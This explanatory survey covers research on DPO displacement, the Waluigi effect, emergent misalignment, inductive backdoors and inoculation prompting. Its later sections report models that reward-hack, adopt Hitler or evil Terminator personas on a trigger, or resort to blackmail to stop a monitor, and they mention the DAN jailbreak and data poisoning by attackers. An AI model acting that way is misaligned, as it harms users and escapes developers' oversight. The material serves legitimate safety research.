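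A loss that limits displacement, the fall in probability of preferred answers, may not make a model better at its task. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school math problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None was significantly more accurate than plain DPO, including the variants designed to limit displacement. Li didn't measure displacement, so those variants may still have limited it.

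### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Most direct measurements of displacement come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but it probably occurs in other models too. Pipano and colleagues list Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4, which has 340 billion parameters, among the works that observed it. *ACPO* (2026) also found it in models that process images as well as text, where the preferred answers became more likely at first and then less likely, as "No" does in the example with three words. None of these studies repeated the refusal experiment on a much larger model, so it is unclear whether the reversal would be as severe there.

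A related problem occurs in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a question. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied one training step at a time to math questions. For some questions, the correct answers gained very little probability or lost some.

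The cause resembles the one in DPO. A wrong answer may contain mostly correct steps, and penalizing all of it also penalizes correct answers that share those steps. Removing the penalties let correct answers gain much more probability in most cases, but it lowered one model's average accuracy on math tests by 1.3 points, so penalizing wrong answers is useful overall. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that did the most harm worked better, raising a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 33.9% to 36.3%.

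The damage can build up when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, an overlapping team (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. From about step 60, correct answers lost probability even while the model's rewards were still rising. The decline sped up after step 120, and eventually training collapsed and the model produced nonsense. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer did, so training was penalizing many good searches. Adding a penalty that applied only when an answer lost probability prevented the collapse. The model broke down rather than moving toward an opposite answer, but someone watching only the reward would have missed the early stages.

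### Is displacement always a fault?

Some researchers think some displacement is useful. *AlphaPO* (2025) argues that a controlled amount can improve a model, though too much harms it. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) treats displacement as an integral part of learning complex preferences. Preferred answers are often already likely under the model before training. If people value many different qualities in an answer, a model that learns this should spread its probability over more answers, which leaves less for each of those that were already likely.

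This is plausible for open-ended requests, where a good answer can take thousands of forms, so the exact wording in the training data hardly matters. It does not make the refusal results harmless, because there the probability went to answers that the training was supposed to prevent. The disagreement is mostly about how often displacement is harmful, which can't be determined from the average probability of the preferred answers.

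Researchers also disagree about which answers gain the lost probability. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all answers to the one the model already found most likely. In the example with three words, the probability goes to the answer that was least likely at the start. Razin and colleagues' theory allows this because an answer's gain depends on how well its vector lines up with the difference between the pair's vectors. They concede that it is hard to predict which kinds of longer answers will gain.

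Refusals can also fall after DPO for reasons other than displacement. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) applied DPO to models they had already fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests in Arabic. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 92.4% to 89.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 92.8% to 86.1% in Qwen2.5-3B, but rose from 92.8% to 96.2% in Llama-3-8B. Half of the DPO training pairs ranked a helpful answer to a harmless request above a refusal. The models whose refusals fell may have overcorrected toward helpfulness by extending that preference to harmful requests.

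Training can also succeed on its own measure without changing the model's behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an attempt to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. After DPO, the model ranked refusals above harmful answers almost perfectly, yet it still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The training loss could not distinguish this failure from a success or from the reversal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so telling them apart required checking the answers the models wrote.

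## Can steering bring out an opposite persona?

Steering can sometimes bring out an opposite persona. Fine-tuning a helpful model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it answer unrelated questions like a villain. One model trained on a film hero's goals adopted the villain's goals when told it was a certain year. There is much less evidence that training a model to be good generally makes it easier to turn bad. Most of the relevant tests found either no difference or that such training helped.

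### The Waluigi effect

A persona is a consistent character that a model's outputs express, such as the helpful assistant. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) proposed that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where Waluigi is the evil counterpart of the hero Luigi.

The argument is that models learn to predict text, and stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits, so a description of one makes the other more likely to appear. *101 Dalmatians*, for example, introduces a kind couple who love dogs, then Cruella de Vil. Similarly, if a forum bans discussion of pink elephants, its users have probably been discussing them.

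Describing a polite, honest and cautious assistant means picking out those traits from all possible ones. After that, describing the opposite character only requires reversing them. A developer who has trained a model to be a good assistant may therefore have already supplied most of the information needed to specify a bad one.

Finally, a deceptive character can act like a good one before turning bad. Polite replies fit both a good assistant and a bad one pretending to be good, but a single cruel reply almost rules out the good one. Nardo concluded that a conversation can shift from good to bad much more easily than it can shift back, and that a long enough conversation will eventually turn bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly, would not remove the deceptive character, because that character also gives the answers people want.

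### Objections to the argument

Commenters on Nardo's post disputed the claim that a long conversation must eventually bring out the opposite persona. Suppose a good character always says "A", a bad one says "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the model initially gives each character a 50% chance. Every "A" is evidence for the good character, and after ten of them the probability of the bad character is only 1 in 1,025. At the start, the chance that "B" will ever appear is no more than 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

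Other commenters defended Nardo by pointing out that a model can use only a limited amount of text. If it could use only the last ten letters, the probability of the bad character would never fall below 1 in 1,025, and "B" would eventually appear. Nardo later conceded that the turn to the bad character is not inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever.

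Nardo's main evidence was Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot also known as Sydney. In a published list of its worst conversations, it switched from polite to rude but never back. This is weak evidence because people shared these conversations for having gone wrong, so the list can't show how often the chatbot turned rude or how often it recovered. Some commenters also suspected that Bing Chat had received less RLHF than ChatGPT, or none. If so, its rudeness may have come from too little training toward politeness rather than too much.

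The argument about RLHF also has a gap. A deceptive character that behaves perfectly throughout training earns the same rewards as a good one, which explains why training might fail to remove it, but not why training would strengthen it relative to the good character.

Many properties also lack a single opposite. The opposite of a careful doctor might be a careless doctor, a quack or a poisoner. If any bad behavior counts as the opposite, almost any failure will seem to confirm the theory.

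### A mathematical version

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that something like the Waluigi effect must occur under certain conditions. They treat a model as a weighted combination of personas. If persona i gives output o the probability P_i(o) and has weight β_i, the model's probability for o is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

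The weights add up to 1, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In a hypothetical example, a model can reply either kindly or cruelly. A kind persona has log-odds of +2 in favor of a kind reply, a cruel persona has −2, and a neutral persona has 0. The model's log-odds are the weighted average of the three personas' log-odds.

| | Kind weight | Cruel weight | Neutral weight | Log-odds | Kind replies |
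|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Kind persona strengthened | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Same, with the output held constant | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the last row, the kind persona has gained weight but the model is no kinder, so the cruel persona must also have gained weight, cancelling the effect. The theorem generalizes this to any case where the kind persona gains weight and the output changes by less than that gain alone would cause. Some opposing persona must then also gain weight, unless other personas on the kind side lose weight.

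The condition is hard to meet because someone who trains a model to be kinder wants its output to change. If the training works, as in the second row, the cruel persona does not necessarily grow. Lee and colleagues present the result as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such personas in any particular model.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The Waluigi effect combines three claims, each of which needs a different test.

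| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model represents the opposite persona | Find an internal feature of the persona and see whether changing it changes the behavior |
| The opposite persona is easy to reach | Measure how little prompting, training or steering brings it out |
| Training toward the good persona made the opposite easier to reach | Apply the same pressure to models with and without that training |

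Only the third claim describes a boomerang effect. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, illustrates the difference. One well-known jailbreak told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Its success showed that a rebellious persona was easy to reach, but not that safety training had made it easier to reach, since a model without such training might have complied without any trick.

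### Does the model represent a bad persona?

Some of the best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, reproduced this result and found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice or secure code did not have this effect.

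In emergent misalignment, bad training on one topic led to bad behavior so far beyond that topic that the training seemed to have brought out a whole character. This is not itself a boomerang effect, because the behavior changed in the same direction as the training.

To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into features. They found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, selected the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training, and added each one to the original model's activations, much like a steering vector. Ten features influenced misalignment especially strongly.

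The most powerful feature was called "toxic persona." In ordinary text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks that asked the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, while subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features represented sarcasm, including one for sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense.

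Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this is one way to fit the examples. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model behaves worse in general.

Later studies support parts of this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a model can also pick up traits from new stories about human characters who resemble it. One hundred stories about sabotage, or 1.7%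 of the training text, were enough to make a model adopt the behavior in response to a trigger.

Both results fit Nardo's idea that the bad persona comes from fiction, but neither tests the further idea that describing a hero evokes the matching villain.

There is also evidence that emergent misalignment is more than a general evil persona, which should be about as evil on one subject as on another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested this on four open models. After training on insecure code, the models gave less evil answers the further a question was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When a prompt instead told the models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. In one model, Olmo-3.1-32B, the two correlations were nearly the same.

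*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code gave ratings close to the top of the scale, whereas the original models gave more varied ratings when they played toxic characters. Persona features help control the misaligned behavior, but a misaligned model still differs from a normal model playing a villain.

### How easy is the bad persona to reach?

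A small amount of fine-tuning is often enough to bring out an opposite persona. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad sports advice. Each version answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times. The medical and sports versions gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, and the financial version did so 35% of the time. Turner and colleagues had earlier reached 40% in a model with 14 billion parameters, with 99% of its answers still coherent.

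Training data that is only partly bad can also cause misalignment. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active with just 5% bad data, even though the model gave no misaligned answers on their test at that level.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though it gives the model only a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. Some of the models rewarded for bad answers referred to another persona, such as a "bad boy" or DAN, in their written reasoning. Because a score carries so little information, Wang and colleagues think the training may have drawn on a persona the model already represented.

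*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) helps explain why training produces broad misalignment instead of just the narrow behavior in the examples. A model can learn only the narrow behavior, but in the paper's experiments this required an extra penalty in the loss. Without the penalty, the model learned the general solution, which fitted the data better and was less sensitive to small changes.

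The good persona can be easy to recover too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. This suggests that the move from good to bad can be reversed, although Nardo's argument was about conversations, in which the model's weights do not change.

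When asked to role-play, language models are less convincing as villains than as moral characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked many leading models to play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The average score for staying in character fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains. The models often replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but they did not test the same models without it, and villains may be harder to portray.

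### Does training a model to be good make it easier to turn?

In one of the more direct tests, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with "helpful-only" versions that had not learned to refuse harmful requests. If safety training made the opposite persona easier to reach, the same bad training should have made the ordinary models more misaligned than the helpful-only ones.

When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers, safety training made no meaningful difference. When they used reinforcement learning on another OpenAI model, o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so safety training seems to have offered some protection there. The comparison isn't perfect, because the helpful-only models had also learned to be useful assistants and so already had part of the good persona.

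*Context Awareness* tested a wider range of personas by first training a model to adopt one, then fine-tuning it on data that causes emergent misalignment. Every persona, even those with no obvious connection to safety, reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers. The result mostly held in Llama-3.1-8B, but training that model to be sarcastic made it far more vulnerable to misalignment. Several of the features that Wang and colleagues linked to misalignment represent sarcasm, so this exception looks more like one bad trait leading to another than a good trait producing its opposite.

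Asking for a good persona in a prompt does not seem to backfire either, at least on average. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measured Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in models with different system prompts. Telling a model that it was a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" lowered all three. Nardo could reply that a deceptive character would also give reassuring answers on a personality test, but the theory is then hard to test unless it also predicts when the character will reveal itself.

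### Training models on 15 values

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model toward one value also strengthens others. They used eight open models and 15 values, ranging from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. For each value, they collected pairs of answers in which only one expressed it, then used DPO to train the model to prefer that one. In their main tests, they also used a system prompt instructing the model to express the value.

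They then measured how often the models refused 500 harmful instructions. On average, models trained toward empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often than the original models, while those trained toward violence or deception refused less often. This suggests that training toward good values doesn't usually strengthen the opposite values, since that would have made the first group refuse less often.

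Steering toward creativity lowered refusals more than steering toward any other value, including violence and deception. This is a harmful side effect, but it does not show an opposite persona, because a creative model is not the opposite of a safe one.

Arora and colleagues also report that training toward one value sometimes led models to express contrasting ones. In the clearest example, trying to induce deception in models that had already learned to follow instructions produced answers that most often expressed transparency, accountability and understanding. At first glance, this looks like a Waluigi effect in reverse, with a bad character bringing out a good one.

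A simpler explanation is that the deception training mostly failed. The models were tested on essays and other writing about political issues, where there is little reason to deceive anyone. Transparency was also among the most common values in models trained toward honesty, fairness, privacy, justice or legality, so it may be common in these models' answers regardless of training. The list of most common values does not compare transparency before and after the deception training, so it cannot show a reversal. Arora and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training took precedence.

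These averages could still hide a bad persona that appears only in certain situations. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a character learned in training can stay dormant in ordinary tests until a trigger activates it. Tests for an opposite persona therefore need to include the prompts most likely to bring it out.

### The good Terminator and the bad one

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model that took on the opposite of the persona it was trained on. The title character of the 1984 film *The Terminator* is a killer robot, but in the sequel a robot of the same kind is the hero. The researchers fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that matched the good Terminator's. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reports that the model adopted the bad Terminator's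 goals when told that the year was 1984.

This is the best example of the third claim. The training examples all expressed good goals, yet the trained model adopted murderous goals when prompts mentioned 1984. This is a boomerang effect on those prompts, assuming that the original model would not have adopted such goals just because of the date. The result doesn't show that the training made the model worse on average.

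Two other experiments in the same paper suggest why this happened. A model trained to use outdated names for birds behaved as if it were in the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model learned 90 harmless facts, such as a love of Wagner, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and then adopted a Hitler persona. In each case, the model seems to have inferred a broader pattern that explained the examples. For the Terminator data, that pattern was a film character, and the year determined which version the model should play.

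The experiment therefore fits Nardo's idea that stories link good characters to bad ones, but its conditions were unusual. The training data pointed to a character with a famous evil version, and the prompt contained a cue for that version. Data that trains a model to be polite or honest does not normally point to one such character. Developers can still create such a link by accident, and an attacker could create one on purpose with data that looks harmless. A related problem can occur with inoculation prompting, which uses prompts that permit bad behavior during training. With some of these prompts, even an instruction with the opposite meaning can bring the behavior back.

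The Terminator model also learned something more specific than a general switch between good and evil. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looked for such a switch in Qwen3-8B. One set of internal features controlled several ordinary backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off, but did not reliably control a backdoor that the model had inferred from a broader pattern, as in the Terminator experiment. Only two features consistently controlled that backdoor, and both were specific to its subject matter, Hebrew text and Israel. A developer who searches for one "evil" feature could therefore miss a persona tied to a particular story or topic.

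An opposite persona can also produce a reversal without anything like reactance, since a prompt that mentions a year doesn't order the model to do anything. If a persona causes the reversal, it should depend on which character the prompt suggests, so a polite mention of 1984 should work as well as a forceful one.

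## Why can permitting bad behavior in training reduce it later?

A developer can sometimes make a model behave better by requesting bad behavior during training and then removing the request, a method called inoculation prompting. Because the request explains the bad behavior in the training data, training changes the model's general character less. The method works well in many tests, but the model may learn to behave badly whenever a prompt resembles the request. In one experiment, even a prompt with the opposite meaning triggered bad behavior.

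### How inoculation prompting works

Training data often teach a model something unwanted along with something useful. For example, a set of programming solutions may include code that passes its tests only because the programmer typed in the expected results. A model trained on these solutions learns to program, but it also learns reward hacking, or earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task.

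Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data but not the answers. The developer adds to each training prompt a sentence that requests or permits the unwanted behavior, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case." The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and leaves the sentence out when people use the model.

Two teams tested the idea at the same time, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) mostly studied whether a model could still learn the useful part of flawed data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) mostly studied how bad behavior spreads beyond the training examples.

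In a harmless first demonstration, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for other questions. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the prompts instead mentioned capitals, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

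### Why the request matters

Fine-tuning changes a model more when the model was unlikely to produce the training answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the unwanted behavior less surprising, so the model has less to learn.

A simplified model with invented figures shows how this could work. Let g be the log-odds of a bad answer without the inoculation prompt, and let c be the amount the prompt adds to g. At first g is −4, so about 2% of answers are bad without the prompt. In the training data 90% are bad, a log-odds of 2.2. Training with the prompt changes g and c by equal amounts until their sum is 2.2. Without the prompt, training changes only g.

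| Prompt during training | c before training | g after training | Bad answers without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.2 | 90% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0 | −0.9 | 29% |
| Request for the behavior | 5 | −3.4 | 3% |
| Very effective request | 7 | −4.4 | 1% |

The very effective request initially makes 95% of answers bad, a higher share than in the training data. Training therefore lowers g, and the model ends up better behaved than it started. A commenter on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, who had worked on the method, similarly argued that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, and that training therefore does not strengthen a reward-hacking persona.

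If this account is right, the prompts that bring out the most bad behavior before training should work best as inoculation prompts. In four of their five comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between how much bad behavior a prompt brought out and how well it worked as inoculation. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out any reward hacking, because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, but several still worked as inoculation.

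Permitting bad behavior in the prompt may prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model learns a bad character instead of a single bad habit. Code with a hidden security flaw suggests a malicious programmer, unless the user asked for flawed code to show a class. If the prompt includes that request, the model can learn to write such code without also adopting a malicious character.

### What the first experiments found

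Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned small models on four kinds of data, each teaching a useful skill and an unwanted behavior.

| Skill | Unwanted behavior | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Passing only the visible test | Less reward hacking and more correct code |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Assuming that reviews mentioning ambiance are positive | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
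| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with users' wrong answers | Most prompts saying the user was right reduced sycophancy |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | Four of five prompts reduced it |

In the programming experiment, every training solution was a reward hack, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen2-7B wrote correct code more often than before training. The model could still learn format and syntax from these solutions. Prompts unrelated to reward hacking, such as "Do not write any code in C#", were much less effective.

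Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. A reduction in sycophancy may also be less useful than it sounds. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim on a version of the divisor task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts.

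Tan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, one reward hacking, and one only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset.

For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often had subtle errors also worked, but a placebo prompt with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that inoculation had a larger effect than placebo prompts. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

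### Steering toward the bad trait during training

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's activations, a method called preventative steering. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning, then removes it afterward. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, the weights need to change less to fit the bad examples. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the method as a variant of inoculation prompting.

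By the same reasoning, steering away from the trait during training could backfire. In the simplified model, a fixed vector with an effect of −5 would lower the starting log-odds from −4 to −9. Training would then have to raise g to 7.2 to match the data, and once the developer removed the vector, more than 99% of answers would be bad. A developer who wants to subtract a bad trait should therefore do so during deployment, not while training the model on examples of it.

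### How much of the benefit is dependence on the prompt?

In the simplified model, the irrelevant sentence also reduced bad behavior, from 90% to 29%, although it had no effect on the model before training. The model learned half of the behavior as a response to that sentence, so half of the change disappeared when the sentence was removed.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that this kind of dependence explains part of the published benefit. They repeated seven experiments from the two original papers, adding irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In five of the seven, at least one irrelevant prompt suppressed some of what the model had learned. In the Spanish experiment, irrelevant prompts instead made the learned traits generalize more.

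Useful skills can also come to depend on the prompt. In several experiments, a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both the bad behavior and the skill that the developer wanted to keep. Riché and Warncke tried to prevent this by rewording the prompt thousands of ways, so that the model could not rely on one exact sentence. This usually restored the useful skill, but it often restored the bad behavior too. With insecure code, rewording removed the entire benefit of inoculation.

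This does not show that all of the benefit came from dependence on a fixed sentence, because rewording may also interfere with genuine inoculation. Riché and Warncke could not determine exactly how much each effect contributed, and they ran each condition only once. They still think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the benefit when the method works well. Two results support this view. The placebo prompts failed, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that some protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If the model had only learned to misbehave in response to the prompt, that test should have shown no protection.

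### Prompts that bring the behavior back

A model that has learned to misbehave in response to a prompt may do so again when given a similar one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title term for emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues resembling the training data. An ordinary safety test without those cues would not detect it.

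One of their tests used the 90 harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. The training questions asked for answers in an unusual format, and the Hitler persona appeared only when a later question asked for that format. To inoculate GPT-4.1 against the persona, they trained it with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." They trained ten models this way, then asked each one its name 1,000 times, requesting the unusual format each time. The table shows how often the models answered "Hitler".

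| System prompt in the test | Without inoculation | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0% to 1% in seven of ten models |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The second row shows a clear boomerang effect for that prompt. Inoculation turned a sentence that had suppressed the persona into one that almost always produced it. The third row is harder to interpret because the request to be funny also made the persona more common in models without inoculation.

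The inoculated models also called themselves Hitler at substantial rates even when the system prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Some seemingly unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt had a similar effect. Training had probably linked the persona to words such as "adopt" and "unexpected", and adding "Never" did not break that link. This resembles priming, except that the model learned the association during fine-tuning.

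A different inoculation prompt can make the trigger much narrower. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models with a prompt asking for answers that "a well-known 20th-century person might have given" to personal questions. These models never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. They did so 90% of the time with the training prompt and often with close paraphrases, but not when the researchers removed only "well-known" or "20th-century". Inoculation can therefore create triggers that mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt, but it does not always do so.

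Innocent prompts can also bring back misalignment learned from insecure code. After inoculating GPT-4.1 with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", Dubiński and colleagues tried prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The highest rate of misaligned answers across all the system prompts they tried was 31%. The innocent prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

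Inoculation did not remove all of the misalignment, but there is no sign that it made these models worse than they would have been without it. In two related experiments, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code without inoculation gave misaligned answers 36% and 58% of the time with no trigger.

Tan and colleagues had also noticed that a system prompt about writing code could bring misalignment back. They give the prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another, so their result is weak evidence that a prompt with the opposite meaning can trigger misalignment.

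### Diluting or correcting the bad data

Conditional misalignment also occurs with methods other than inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. The rate rose to 25% when they added a system prompt with instructions to format answers as Python text. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22%.

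The cue that triggers misaligned behavior can be a subject as well as a format. Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good examples afterward worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o models that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. The earlier finding that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment may overstate the effect, because the models were not tested for such triggers.

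### Training on the model's own answers

The trigger may be weaker with on-policy training, in which the developer trains the model on answers it wrote itself with the inoculation prompt in place. These answers are already likely under the prompt, so the model has less to learn from them than from another model's answers.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with trivia questions paired with confident wrong answers, such as the claim that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. The inoculation prompts told the models to answer trivia questions incorrectly but behave normally otherwise. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when given the exact inoculation prompt.

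| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

On-policy training helped the first two models but made little difference to Qwen3-32B. For GPT-4.1, it also removed the misalignment that appeared when the prompt instead asked for right answers.

Another test used answers from five models, sorted by how likely the model being trained was to give them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% with the most likely answers to 8.7% with much less likely ones. Training without inoculation led to misaligned answers 18% to 25% of the time under the same prompt. Inoculation therefore reduced misalignment in this test even when the trigger was present, the opposite of the Hitler result.

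Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when it learned from Qwen3-32B's reasoning and answers, and 6.3% of the time when the reasoning was removed from the same data. Reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" may work like a longer inoculation prompt, because it gives an innocent explanation for the lie. Dubiński and colleagues compare the 3.1% with the earlier 18.4%, but the 18.4% comes from a separate set of answers, so the reasoning probably accounts for only part of the difference.

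These results may help explain why the method seems to work well at Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues there, in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude. The 2025 study used reinforcement learning, so the models learned from their own answers, including their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so they could not show how strong the triggers would be with it.

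### Documents that made misalignment worse

An inoculation prompt helps only if the developer controls the prompts used in training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a model could instead learn in advance that reward hacking was acceptable. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws, then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on a mix of these documents and ordinary text.

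The documents seemed to work. The model spoke more favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate, and judged examples of its own reward hacking less harshly. Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to train it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so that it learned to cheat.

They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another AI model probed for bad behavior. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking the law or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them.

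The documents therefore backfired. There were only five training runs without the documents and four with them, but the two ranges do not overlap, and the average was higher with the documents on all ten measures. Some of the harm came before the model learned to cheat, since the documents alone made it more likely to misbehave in the blackmail scenario. The gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out.

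Inoculation prompts did work in the same setting. With a system prompt saying that reward hacking was "considered aligned behavior in this case", models learned to cheat but were about as well behaved as models that had never cheated. Inoculation prompts also helped models trained on the documents, although one was unreliable.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. To test whether documents can create a new association, they wrote 19,000 more that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents used that kind of moral reasoning more often. Adding an association may therefore be easier than removing one, but the experiments used only one model and one set of programming problems. It may also matter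 that a developer can remove a prompt after training, whereas the documents' effects remain in the model's weights.

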